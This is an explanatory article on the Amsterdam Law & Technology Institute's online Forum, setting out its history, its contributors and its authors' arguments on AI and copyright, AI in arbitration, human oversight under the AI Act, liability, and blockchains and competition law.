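# The ALTI Forum: the online publication of the Amsterdam Law &amp; Technology Institute

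## What is the ALTI Forum, and how does it work?

The ALTI Forum is the online publication of the Amsterdam Law & Technology Institute (ALTI), a research institute at the law faculty of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. It is a section of the institute's website where legal scholars publish short pieces on subjects such as artificial intelligence, blockchains, content moderation and competition law. Some of these scholars work at ALTI, but judging by the institute's newsletters, more work elsewhere.

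Those newsletters, which ALTI sends to a public mailing list, are also the best guide to how the Forum works. They are chatty and irregular, and they leave some basic questions unanswered.

### The institute behind it

The university's group working on computers and law began as the Computer/Law Institute of 1984, which was followed by the Center for Law and Internet of 2010 and then by ALTI, according to *New research program Law & Technology, and new co-directors ALTI* (2023), a notice on the university's research portal. The notice dates ALTI's start to "approximately 2018" and its official kickoff meeting to 8 November 2021. By May 2022 the institute was mailing out lists of new pieces.

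The institute is fairly small. Magnet.me's *Assistant Professor Law & Technology* (2026), a job advertisement from April, puts the team at "over 10 specialists", who run 20 bachelor's and master's courses. Since 2023 the faculty has also had a separate, broader Law & Technology research programme. According to VU Amsterdam's *Law & Technology*, the programme brings together all the university's legal academics with an interest in technology, including specialists in space law, digital tax and labour law.

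It is hard to establish who has directed ALTI. Rob van den Hoven van Genderen ran its predecessor, the Center for Law and Internet, according to an undated profile, Robohub's *Rob van den Hoven van Genderen*. In June 2022 Thibault Schrepel, a scholar of competition law, signed a mailing as ALTI's co-director. The title implies at least one other director, whom the mailing does not name. The notice of 15 September 2023 has "new co-directors" in its title, but its abstract covers the institute's history and gives no names, so it is unclear from the abstract who took over and whether Schrepel stayed on.

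He certainly remained closely involved. Schrepel (2025) wrote *Invitation* on behalf of the ALTI board in April 2025, and he was still signing for the ALTI team in June 2026. He also directs the faculty's research programme. His current VU Amsterdam profile, *dr. Thibault Schrepel, LLM*, lists him as an associate professor at ALTI and does not mention a directorship of the institute.

### What a contribution looks like

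ALTI calls a single Forum piece a "contribution", though its newsletters also use "piece", "short article" and "blog post". They give no standard length. Four ALTI members wrote one of the longer contributions, which ALTI called an "in-depth analysis" of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive. The web address of that analysis ends in "part 1", so at least some contributions seem to run in instalments.

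Several short pieces on ALTI's site accompany longer research. Schrepel's "Big Tech and Web3", from early 2023, linked to the full paper. A June 2022 post on the legal definition of the sharing economy (companies such as Uber and Airbnb) summarised a 2021 article in a Fordham University law journal.

A quick Forum piece can also come before a journal article. The European Commission proposed its AI liability rules in September 2022, and the Forum published the four-author analysis before Christmas. By the following April, one of the four, Ioana Bratu, had a journal article on the same proposals, according to that month's newsletter (ALTI, 2023). Other contributions have led to recorded conversations. Dan Burk wrote for the Forum on AI creativity and later discussed it with ALTI on video. Chris Berg of RMIT University in Melbourne wrote on the origins of blockchains and then came to Amsterdam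 for a "fireside chat" about virtual worlds.

In 2022 Schrepel sent the announcement lists from his own university address. A typical entry gave the author, a one-sentence description of the subject and a link, though in June he also pasted in the opening lines of most pieces. From December 2022 the newsletters came from the institute's general address and had more connected prose and fewer emojis. Authors' institutions sometimes announced their pieces too.

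### Who edits it, and who may write

The newsletters don't name an editor for the Forum or describe a review process, so it is unclear from them whether contributions are peer reviewed. Publication by a university institute does not by itself mean that a contribution was peer reviewed.

The evidence on who may write for the Forum is slightly better, but indirect. In its December newsletter, ALTI (2022) called outside authors "guest scholars" and their work "guest contributions", which suggests they were invited. The newsletters of that winter also carried an open call for conference abstracts and another for scholars "from all backgrounds" to join the Law + Tech Circle, a discussion group that Schrepel coordinates, but none for Forum pieces. This supports invitation only weakly, since an editor can accept unsolicited drafts without advertising for them. No newsletter states who is eligible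 or how to submit.

### What it has published, and when

Seven ALTI newsletters from May 2022 to May 2023 give a partial timeline, and four of them announce pieces of the Forum's kind.

The first is from 14 May 2022, when Schrepel (2022) announced five pieces in *ALTI updates*. Ryan Whalen wrote on computational law and patents, Schrepel on business models and law, Catalina Goanta and Jerry Spanakis on content moderation, and Kelsie Nabben on data management by decentralised autonomous organisations (groups that manage their rules and funds partly through software on a blockchain). The fifth was a response to the British government on data protection after Brexit.

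Schrepel's *ALTI updates* (2022) of 30 June added four more: his own "Law + Technology", the post on the sharing economy, Rochelle Dreyfuss on trade secrets and Rebecca Tushnet on American attempts to regulate content moderation. It also included a list of summer recommendations, which the count below excludes.

Then comes the richest of the newsletters, from 23 December 2022. It is also the only one of the seven in which ALTI uses the name "ALTI Forum". Besides Burk, Berg and the four-author analysis, ALTI credited the Forum with these contributions:

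- Schrepel's proposal for an "Antitrust API", software to automate compliance with EU competition law
- Giancarlo Frosio on algorithmic creativity and the EU's Court of Justice
- Brian Frye on lawsuits over NFTs, the blockchain tokens that people trade as collectibles
- Anna Schröder on biometric surveillance
- David Rossati on blockchain prototypes for the carbon market under the Paris Agreement

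On 14 February 2023, ALTI added "Big Tech and Web3" and Tina van der Linden's "AI: We Need Another Hero!" to the Forum (ALTI, 2023). Van der Linden asks whether a human overseer can act as a safety valve for high-risk AI.

That makes 19 pieces.

| Newsletter | Pieces | By ALTI members | By outside authors | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| June 2022 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
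| December 2022 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| February 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 6 | 11 | 2 |

ALTI describes only the eight pieces in the December row as Forum contributions. The other eleven probably belong to the Forum too, because they appeared on the same website, in the same style and often with the same sort of web address, but ALTI does not say so in the newsletters. Guests outnumber members by six to two among the eight, and by eleven to six when the others are included. Schrepel wrote four of the six pieces by members.

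Two cases are unclear. The June mailing names no author for the sharing-economy post, and Schrepel credited the response on British data protection to "W. Damien and colleagues". "W. Damien" may be a misspelling of Wes Damen, whose university address appears in a later newsletter. If so, the members' total rises to seven.

ALTI does not introduce any author in these lists as a practising lawyer, judge or regulator, and it presents its December guests as scholars. Some of them may practise on the side, but on this evidence the Forum's writers in 2022 and early 2023 were academics.

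The count is certainly too low, because ALTI introduced its December examples with "such as" and a newsletter lists only a selection. The count is better evidence of the kind of author the Forum attracts than of how much it publishes.

There is less evidence of Forum contributions after February 2023. In March, ALTI (2023) reported on a study of how the public would handle online misinformation and on a report about the EU's proposed rules against child sexual abuse material. In April, it covered a working paper by Schrepel on innovation in competition law and looked back at a conference with more than 120 participants. ALTI's *May Newsletter* (2023) was limited to talks, panels and a moot court. Some of this material is on ALTI's website, but ALTI did not present any of it as a Forum contribution.

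The later mailings are mostly invitations. ALTI's *Speaker series* (2024) advertised monthly lunchtime lectures, and in June 2026 ALTI (2026) invited readers to hear a judge of the EU's General Court on AI in judicial settings and, two weeks later, the economist Jason Potts. The institute is plainly still active, but the mailings are poor evidence of whether the Forum was equally busy in these years, because a lecture invitation would not list new articles. Forum articles could also be missed in the university's records. In its profile of Arno Lodder, a professor at ALTI, VU Amsterdam lists two web publications, from December 2024 and April 2025, without recording where they appeared.

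The latest contribution found is probably Marco Giacalone's "From the Chessboard to Private Justice", on AI in arbitration, mediation and other private ways of settling disputes. DIKE, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel that Giacalone co-directs, announced it as part of the ALTI Forum. The announcement has no visible date. The piece may have appeared after the seven newsletters, none of which mentions it, but February 2023 remains the last firm date in this timeline.

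### Two publications with which it is easily confused

The *Amsterdam Law Forum* has nearly the same name and comes from the same law faculty, but it is a separate blog on international and transnational law. Students manage, edit and publish it, according to VU Amsterdam's *Amsterdam Law Forum*, and its editors openly ask students, staff, alumni and others to submit. It therefore has a published submission policy, which ALTI's newsletters lack.

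The confusion gets worse with older material. The *Amsterdam Law Forum* used to appear in issues, and VU Amsterdam's *Archive ALF* still holds the earlier articles. The board's *Editorial Note Autumn Issue* (2022) introduces two peer-reviewed articles and an opinion piece. One of the two articles covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems in public organisations, a question very close to the one van der Linden took up on ALTI's site about three months later. Both publications also cover technology, and van der Linden and Schrepel spoke at the *Amsterdam Law Forum*'s conference in 2023. A citation to "the Forum" in Amsterdam is therefore worth checking, particularly where peer review matters.

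The *Network Law Review* is linked to the Forum through Schrepel, who founded it. His university profile lists it next to his podcast as his own project. It has its own website and newsletter. On 30 June 2022, the day he mailed out ALTI's summer list, Schrepel (2022) also posted his monthly reading suggestions on the *Review*'s site. The *Review* also publishes symposia, and Weizenbaum-Institut's *Dr. Thibault Schrepel, LL.M* mentions one that he was to put together during a fellowship in Germany. An article of his on digital competition could plausibly have appeared in either publication, so his name alone is not enough to identify which one published it.

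(ALTI has also used the word "forum" for an event, the Competition Law Doctoral Forum of April 2025, where PhD candidates presented their research. That was a one-day meeting in Amsterdam.)

### Three EU laws that come up often

ALTI gave its 2023 conference the theme "Cyberlaw: Finally Getting Its Act(s) Together?", after what it called an "avalanche" of EU regulation. Three of the laws from those years need an introduction because they form the background to much of the writing on ALTI's site. Dates matter with all three, since a 2022 contribution about the AI Act, for instance, concerns a draft.

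The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation of AI systems, and it imposes stricter duties on systems that pose more risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy obligations on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products, so the current timetable for these duties is worth checking.

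The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules of conduct in advance for the largest digital platforms, which the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above its rivals' and must let people uninstall most preinstalled apps. The DMA has applied since May 2023, and the first six gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024. As of late 2026, it applies in full.

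The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content, user complaints and systemic risks. All but the smallest platforms must explain their decisions to remove content and give users a way to contest them. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. The DSA has applied to these very large platforms since 2023 and to the rest since February 2024.

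## What have its authors argued about artificial intelligence?

At least seven Forum pieces deal mainly with AI or with software that does legal work. ALTI announced most of them in a line or two that gave the author's question but rarely the answer. The exception is Marco Giacalone's essay on private disputes, which his research group in Brussels summarised at some length. He asks what people should still do themselves once software can do much of the work, and several of the other pieces raise a similar question.

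### AI creativity and the reasons for copyright

Dan L. Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, wrote for the Forum in 2022 on the challenges that AI creativity poses for intellectual property, such as copyright and patents. ALTI gave no further detail. In 2023 he published "Cheap Creativity and What It Will Do" in the *Georgia Law Review*. In *Dan Burk on AI, Art & Creativity*, an interview on the podcast Ipse Dixit, he suggested that we learn more about copyright and creativity by watching how copyright works in practice than by treating it as an abstraction.

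The title of the 2023 article refers to a well-known economic problem. A novel may take two years to write and a second to copy. Without an exclusive right, a copier could undersell the author, who might then not write another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes copyright as a system for encouraging creativity that assumes only humans can create. If software can produce a decent illustration for a few cents, nobody needs decades of exclusive rights as a reward for making it. Human illustrators still need to earn a living, though, and now have a very cheap competitor. This weakens the incentive argument for protecting machine output but not the argument for protecting human work.

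One can object that the few cents leave out most of the cost, since somebody had to build the model. But developers already earn money from subscriptions and can protect their software in other ways, so it isn't obvious that they also need copyright in every picture. (This is the general economic argument. Burk's Forum piece may have taken it somewhere else.)

The US Copyright Office and a federal appeals court have since affirmed that copyright requires a human author. In January 2025 the Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to count as the author of the output. People can still claim copyright in what they add, for example by editing or arranging the material. The Office also considered incentives and found that nobody had made the case for extra protection of AI-generated work. Two months later the appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, a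 computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of an image. The court relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act, which ties the length of protection to the author's life and lets heirs inherit the copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

Copyright protection in the EU usually depends on whether a work reflects its author's free and creative choices. In a study for the European Commission, Bernt Hugenholtz, João Pedro Quintais and Daniel Gervais found that computers could not yet produce creative works or inventions fully independently (University of Amsterdam, 2022). That finding has aged badly, but the legal test has held up better, because a person who contributes only a request has made few creative choices however good the software is. A reviewer for Jotwell noted that Hugenholtz and Quintais's article on whether EU copyright protects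 AI-assisted output treats this as a technical legal question and leaves the philosophy of creativity aside. Giancarlo Frosio's 2022 Forum contribution critiques how the EU's Court of Justice deals with algorithmic creativity.

### Software in the patent office

Patent law has a similar human requirement. Li (2026) reports in *The human denominator* that the US patent office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025 and reaffirmed that only humans can be inventors.

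Ryan Whalen's Forum piece, which Schrepel announced in May 2022, analyses how computational law (legal rules and tasks expressed so that software can process them) could help in granting patents.

*Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law*, a book chapter, explains that an intellectual property right is a temporary monopoly in a given territory, so an office that grants a bad patent harms everyone else. Software is well suited to some of a patent examiner's work, especially searching earlier documents to see whether an invention is new. Other parts are harder to automate, such as deciding whether the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field, because a list of documents can't settle that question.

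Patent offices have started by using AI to search for relevant documents. In October 2025 the US office opened a pilot programme in which an AI tool sends applicants a ranked list of up to ten such documents before an examiner takes up the application. The examiner still makes the decision, so the programme falls far short of turning patent law into code.

### Giacalone on private justice

Giacalone's "From the Chessboard to Private Justice" concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "the Future Is Human–Machine Cooperation". He is a research professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and has worked on 17 European and international projects, according to DIKE Research Group's *Prof. Dr. Marco Giacalone*. He also co-edited *The Cambridge Handbook of AI in Civil Dispute Resolution* with Amy Schmitz and Pietro Ortolani, which the ACT project's *Parution d'un nouvel ouvrage collectif* (2026)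 announced in July 2026.

The date of the Forum essay is uncertain. Its attention to generative AI suggests 2023 or later, because few lawyers used the term before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It probably appeared before the summer of 2026, because it isn't among DIKE's latest news items, which run from a call for papers that summer to the autumn.

Giacalone covers arbitration, in which a private decision-maker issues a binding award; mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties agree; direct negotiation; and online dispute resolution, which uses digital tools for any of these. According to the DIKE Research Group, he starts by observing that AI is already changing how people prepare, assess, manage and resolve disputes. Lawyers can use it to prepare a case or predict the result, and some systems resolve disputes automatically. Generative AI can also help with drafting, document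 review, messages between the parties and settlement proposals, and make legal information easier to access.

But Giacalone also sees four risks. The parties may not understand how a system reached its output. It may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. People may defer to the machine even when they have reason not to, which psychologists call automation bias. And the output may be wrong. He considers these risks especially serious in private disputes, where confidentiality and informality may already limit transparency. He proposes designing workflows in which AI makes the process quicker and more accessible while people still exercise judgment and take responsibility.

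The American Arbitration Association (AAA) already has an "AI Arbitrator" that evaluates document-only construction cases and drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine*. In March 2026 the AAA added a simulator that lets one party submit its materials and get a non-binding prediction of the decision. At an arbitration event that year, Ana Serra e Moura also described drafting awards for human review as a use of AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *2026 PAW* (2026). Her panel saw particular value in using AI in sports arbitration, where a competition schedule may leave arbitrators very little time.

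### A dispute over fifteen chairs

The following dispute is an illustration, with invented facts and figures.

A workshop in Ghent sells 40 chairs to a hotel in Utrecht at €600 each. The hotel pays for 25 and withholds €9,000, saying that the other 15 wobble. Under the contract, the hotel must complain in writing within 14 days of delivery, and disputes go to confidential online arbitration.

The workshop's lawyer uses generative AI to draft the claim and find the relevant emails. A predictive tool estimates a 70% chance of recovering the full €9,000, so the platform proposes a settlement of €6,300. The hotel refuses. The platform's software then drafts an award giving the workshop the full amount, because the hotel's first email of complaint came on day 20.

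But the hotel manager had sent photos of the chairs to the workshop's phone on day 9, with a line of text underneath. The message is in the file as an attachment, and the software left it out of its summary. The arbitrator reads the draft, checks the emails it cites, finds them all accurate, and signs.

All four of Giacalone's risks appear here. Nobody told the hotel where the 70% came from, the summary was incomplete, and the arbitrator trusted it. If the hotel finds out, the arbitrator can blame the platform, and the platform can point out that a human signed the award.

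The mistake is also hard to correct. In most countries, a court will not rehear the facts of an arbitration and will set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as an unfair procedure. Confidentiality makes correction harder still, because each losing party sees only its own file, even if the same software overlooks phone messages in a hundred other cases. Journalists and researchers can often compare published court judgments, but only the platform can compare these awards, and it may not want to publish the result.

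The settlement stage was less dangerous because the hotel could say no. But a figure like €6,300 can look more objective than it is, and a small firm without a lawyer may accept it for that reason.

### Does human review still protect the parties?

If reviewers tend to defer, human oversight would achieve much less than Giacalone's conclusion seems to imply. Researchers on automation have long distinguished following a wrong recommendation from missing a problem that the system didn't flag. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey that traces both errors to limited attention. It also cites Mosier and Skitka for the point that people trust an accurate system more, and that the more they trust it, the less likely they are to notice when it fails.

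Some invented numbers show what this could mean for the parties.

| | Wrong drafts per 100 | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong awards per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, alert reviewer | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Weaker system, deferential reviewer | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Better system, deferential reviewer | 4 | 10% | 3.6 |

The better system produces the fewest wrong awards even though its reviewer catches almost no errors. Parties as a group are better off in the last row. But when a party's draft is wrong, the reviewer has only a one in ten chance of noticing, down from one in two in the first row, so the signature on the award gives that party very little protection.

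*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026), an article on English law, considers what it calls the functionalist objection, that if a system's output is as good as a competent tribunal's, the law has no reason to care whether a machine or a person produced it. A second objection is that human decisions are often opaque too, with judges supplying the reasons afterwards. The article answers both by describing adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment, an idea it finds in the rules of natural justice and in statutes such as the Arbitration Act 1996.

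That answer works better for a large dispute than for the chairs. Suppose the arbitrator charges €250 an hour. Reading the whole file takes eight hours and costs €2,000, more than a fifth of the sum in dispute. Skimming the draft takes one hour and costs €250, so most of the saving comes from not reading the file. Giacalone wants both cheaper access to justice and real human responsibility, but in small cases he may have to give up some of one to get the other.

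Leaua (2026), in *UNCITRAL Colloquium on the Use of AI in Dispute Resolution*, takes a stricter view. At a colloquium of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, she proposed that arbitrators should not delegate any reasoning to AI, and that only humans should decide cases that parties want decided on fairness instead of strict law. An AI-drafted award would probably not meet the first proposal, even with careful review. Qerimi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in International Arbitration*, starts from a case in which the lawyers, the experts and the tribunal all rely on AI, so the problem may begin before the award is drafted.

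The legal scholar Melanie Fink, whose work Leiden University (2026) presented in May, accepts that people are poor at double-checking algorithmic output. But they can give those affected a hearing, which may be the best reason to keep a person involved. In the chair dispute, the arbitrator could send the summary to both sides before signing and ask what it leaves out. The hotel would mention the photos within minutes. This takes much less time than eight hours of reading and doesn't depend on the arbitrator being unusually alert. Fink also warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

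The AI Act brings part of this field under its high-risk rules. It covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, and AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The scope of this coverage is still unsettled. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July. Scherer and Pavlovskaya (2026) wrote about the stakes from inside the London Court of International Arbitration in *Why the LCIA and Other Leading Arbitral Institutions Are Speaking Up*. The rules seem fairly clearly to cover a tool that drafts awards, but it is more doubtful that they cover one that only sorts emails, even though the sorting caused the harm in the example.

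### The human in the loop

Tina van der Linden asked whether a human in the loop is a realistic safety valve in *AI: We Need Another Hero!* (Van der Linden-Smith, 2023), written while the AI Act was still a draft. She starts from the point that a high-risk system can meet every requirement and still produce discriminatory or otherwise unfair results. The university's catalogue lists the piece under that title and the surname Van der Linden-Smith, with a date of 9 January 2023 and the ALTI Forum as publisher.

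Her title suggests that the answer is no. So do the titles of her essay "Law Is a Human Enterprise", in the collection *Connected World* (2023), and of a talk she gave in May of that year, "The Incompatibility of Legal and Computational Thinking".

Her doubt was reasonable. *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*, a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW that was also published before the Act became law, pointed to mounting evidence that human oversight is not always reliable. The legislators kept the requirement anyway. Article 14 of the final Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to make overseers aware of automation bias. The Effective Altruism Forum post is therefore too harsh if it means that the article ignores the problem, although warning people about a bias doesn't cure it.

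In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of Article 14, identifies another problem with the Act, which expects oversight both to catch errors and to build public trust in AI. If overseers miss the errors and the public is reassured anyway, the rule has made things worse. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) similarly examines whether the human involvement that EU data protection law and the DSA require is meaningful or symbolic.

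Courts face Van der Linden's question too. The EU's Court of Justice now has an AI ethics charter, and ALTI invited Judge Pēteris Zilgalvis to speak about it in June 2026, especially about human oversight.

### Axel Voss and the AI Act

In late 2022 ALTI recorded a video interview with Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament. The interview was not a Forum contribution. ALTI described its subject as the approaches, philosophies and ambitions of the coming AI Act, but did not report what Voss said.

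Voss's aims are clearer from his work in Parliament, where he steered the May 2022 resolution on AI in a digital age. It warned that the EU was falling behind and called for rules that would leave room for innovation. He later led Parliament's work on the AI Liability Directive. In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025), his adviser Kai Zenner described the European plan as a commercial bet on trust, in which European AI might arrive more slowly but people would want it because it was safe and they would have a clear route to redress if something went wrong.

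By that standard, the Act is a mixed result. It kept the risk-based approach, so most AI systems face few new duties, but legislators added a separate regime for general-purpose models after ChatGPT became popular, which the Commission's 2021 draft did not have. *The Artificial Intelligence act* (2025), a critical overview in a law journal, judges the framework balanced overall but so complex that it could undermine the responsible innovation it is meant to promote. The Commission's later proposal to delay the high-risk duties and simplify the rules moves towards Voss's concern about innovation. The proposal also has critics, among them the Dutch organisation ALLAI, which published an open letter in March 2026 urging the EU to keep the Act's horizontal scope, meaning one set of rules across all sectors.

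In a 2022 Forum contribution, Anna Schröder looked at how the EU's AI Act would interact with biometric surveillance. The Act's final text bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

### The liability law that never came

The redress half of Voss's plan has done much worse. In its 2022 proposal for the AI Liability Directive, the European Commission warned that national courts might adapt existing rules case by case to reach a just result for victims, leaving businesses unsure of their legal position. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output unless the defendant showed otherwise. Victims would still have had to prove fault in most cases, which is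 often the hard part when nobody outside the company can inspect the system.

In an analysis for the Forum, Silvia De Conca, Ioana Bratu, Mark Leiser and Zachary Cooper discussed the proposal's potential gains and pitfalls. Bratu later wrote a journal article on a narrower problem, damage caused by AI that relies on satellite navigation. ALTI summed up her question as whether the European approach was "a bridge to nowhere or a cloud with a silver lining".

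In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* examines that decision critically, and Zenner still argued that June that liability should remain central to EU digital policy. The EU's revised product liability rules give victims some protection. They treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They don't require proof of fault, but they mainly cover death, injury, property damage and lost data, so someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system would have to rely on other laws.

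### Generative AI

No Forum piece named in the newsletters of 2022 and early 2023 is specifically about chatbots or other generative AI, although Burk and Frosio were writing about machine creativity just before these tools became widely popular. ALTI sent out its December 2022 newsletter three weeks after ChatGPT was released. By May 2023 Schrepel was giving a conference talk on "Augmenting Legal Analysis with AI", and ALTI reported general agreement at the conference that people needed to adapt to AI and that regulation should be collaborative. Giacalone's essay is the first known Forum piece that clearly has generative AI as one of its subjects.

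## What have its authors argued about platforms, competition and data?

Thibault Schrepel wrote more of the known Forum pieces on these subjects than anyone else, and his arguments are the easiest to follow because he published parallel or longer versions elsewhere. He argues that blockchains could limit the power of large technology companies, partly by doing work that regulators find difficult. Other contributors wrote about content moderation, shared data and British privacy law.

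### "Business models eat law"

The phrase "business models eat law" comes from Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, who offered it as a slogan at a Stanford conference in 2022. He meant that the business models of big technology companies override the law. Schrepel's reply in the Network Law Review, *What to make of "business models eat law"*, is dated 28 April 2022. Two weeks later, ALTI announced a piece by him on the same phrase, which is probably the same text.

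Schrepel agrees with Lessig and suggests a mechanism. The law tends to hold people liable for what they control. A platform doesn't fully control millions of posts that nobody has checked, so lawmakers ask less of it. His example is the DSA, which EU negotiators had agreed on five days earlier. It requires the largest platforms to take the necessary steps against systemic risks, but not to succeed. Lawyers call this an obligation of means, like a doctor's usual duty to treat a patient with proper care but not necessarily cure him.

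If business models can defeat the law, Schrepel continues, some might also achieve its aims without the cost of drafting and enforcing rules. He has in mind public permissionless blockchains, which anyone can join and no single company runs. On an ordinary social network, each new user makes the service more useful to the others, which gives the company that owns it more power. On a blockchain, many apps can share the same records, so a user can leave one for another without starting again. Schrepel therefore wants governments to drop "technology-neutral" policy, which he calls a gimmick, and deliberately support blockchains.

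The best objection is that if liability follows control, as Schrepel assumes, nobody may be liable for a system that nobody controls. Someone who finds her private photos on a blockchain could have no company to sue and no way to get them removed. Schrepel came close to this point a year later, when he observed that large platforms may decentralise to reduce their liability, and that tougher enforcement makes this more tempting. A pro-blockchain policy could therefore help more companies escape liability, which is what he and Lessig complain about.

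It also matters who is promoting the technology. Schrepel quotes Chris Dixon for the idea that network effects should benefit a shared protocol and not a company. Dixon runs the crypto funds of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so he had a financial interest in the idea. TNI, a research and campaigning institute in Amsterdam, criticises the vague promises of decentralisation that came with Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for blockchains. This doesn't refute Schrepel, but it is a good reason to check who ends up with control.

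### Big Tech and Web3

Schrepel did some of that checking himself. His 2023 article "Big Tech and Web3" is probably a Forum contribution, but he published the research behind it, with the full argument, in *Computer Law & Security Review* as *The Complex Relationship Between Web2 Giants and Web3 Projects* (2023). He also wrote a short introduction to that paper for the *Network Law Review*, which may be the same text as the ALTI article.

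Schrepel claims that "Web2 giants" (Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft) and "Web3 projects" need each other and also compete, and that the giants are in a position to stifle the competition. Web3 projects are services built on public blockchains, such as the social network Steemit and the virtual world Decentraland.

The tech giants hope blockchain features will win back users who distrust them. Instagram, for example, began letting people display NFTs, although Meta dropped the feature in March 2023. Web3 projects, in turn, rent computing power from cloud companies and find users on ordinary social media.

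Web2 companies and Web3 projects have different strengths as competitors. A Web2 company has what Schrepel calls a pilot in the cockpit: managers who can make quick decisions and overrule everybody else. A Web3 project has to build consensus, which is slow, but no manager can impose a direction its users don't want. It can also give tokens to early users, who then have a financial reason to bring in their friends, though a falling token price can drive users away. Schrepel expects both kinds of service to survive.

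A company with a pilot can also act against a rival more easily. Schrepel lists the points at which a Web3 project depends on a larger company, with incidents such as these:

| What Web3 projects need | Company | Schrepel's example |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Amazon | In April 2023 it hosted about 43% of the nodes of the Ethereum blockchain |
| A place to store code | Microsoft | Its GitHub service removed the code of Tornado Cash |
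| Access to phones | Apple | It blocked a version of Coinbase's wallet app, so users couldn't send NFTs from it |
| Access to gamers | Microsoft | Its game *Minecraft* banned NFTs in July 2022 |
| Advertising | Facebook | It banned blockchain advertisements and later allowed them |

A node is a computer that runs the network's software. About 64% of Ethereum's nodes ran on cloud services, and Amazon hosted about 67% of those, or about 43% of all Ethereum nodes. Schrepel writes that Amazon could shut down half of Ethereum's capacity "in just a second".

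That is hard to reconcile with his 2022 essay, where he wrote that no single entity could take a blockchain in a harmful direction. He answers that decentralisation has several layers and changes over time, so dependence on one cloud company doesn't centralise the whole system. This is partly convincing, because if Amazon switched off its nodes, computers elsewhere would still have the ledger, and the owners of the missing nodes could move to another host.

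According to ALTI, Chris Berg's Forum piece traced blockchains to the aim of building "reliable systems out of unreliable parts". This works best when the parts fail separately. If 43% of them have the same host, one fault or decision can take down all those parts at once.

It is less clear that Amazon would want to do this. It earns money from the nodes, and Schrepel himself says Google is competing for the same customers. The one large shutdown he reports was in November 2022, when the German company Hetzner cut off about 20% of the nodes of another blockchain, Solana. Hetzner isn't one of the giants and had no obvious Web3 rival to suppress. GitHub removed Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, after the United States imposed sanctions on it. These incidents show that Web3 projects depend on a few suppliers, but they are weak evidence of an anti-competitive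 strategy.

Apple is a stronger example. In October 2022 it announced a 30% charge on NFT sales inside apps and barred those apps from directing customers to other ways of paying, so it gained directly from the restriction. Schrepel does not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, and he accepts that security or consumer protection may justify some bans.

He concludes that competition authorities should protect Web3 projects from abuse so that users can decide whether they want them. This is a considerable change from the 2022 essay, which presented blockchains as a way to save the state some of the work of enforcement. In the later paper, blockchains need enforcement to protect them because their code cannot counter an advertising ban.

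### Competition law by software

In another Forum piece from 2022, Schrepel proposed an "Antitrust API" to automate compliance with Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. An API is an interface that lets programs exchange information. ALTI's announcement doesn't describe the design.

Software could apply parts of Article 102 quite well. EU courts presume that a dominant company is abusing its position if it sells below its average variable cost (roughly, the extra cost of making each unit). A program could check this from the company's accounts. But it would first have to determine whether the company is dominant. That depends on which other products count as competitors, which lawyers can dispute for years. An API of this kind could probably warn a company about obvious risks, but building one that could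 declare the company compliant would be much harder.

Schrepel is still working on the general idea. In late 2025 he won a €2 million European research grant for ATLANTIS, a project on a legal regime for computational antitrust (the use of software in competition law). According to VU Amsterdam, the project runs from 2026 to 2031.

Schrepel's guide to the AI Act for competition lawyers, the working paper "Decoding the AI Act", appeared outside the Forum. Network Law Review introduced it in October 2023 in *What competition experts should know about the AI Act*. His main point is that knowing the DMA well is no longer enough. He expected the draft AI Act to give competition agencies new procedural powers, and he thought its broad scope would affect competition among the many companies that use or sell AI. The final Act only partly supports the first prediction. Authorities that supervise AI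 systems must send competition authorities any findings that may interest them, but this is a much smaller step than giving competition authorities new powers.

Schrepel also made two submissions to the European Commission on abuse of dominance. ALTI reported them in April 2023, but they were not Forum pieces either. In one, he proposes a "dynamically-as-efficient-competitor test". The existing test is whether a dominant company's conduct could exclude an equally efficient rival. Schrepel's version would presumably give more weight to rivals that could become efficient later, though ALTI doesn't explain it.

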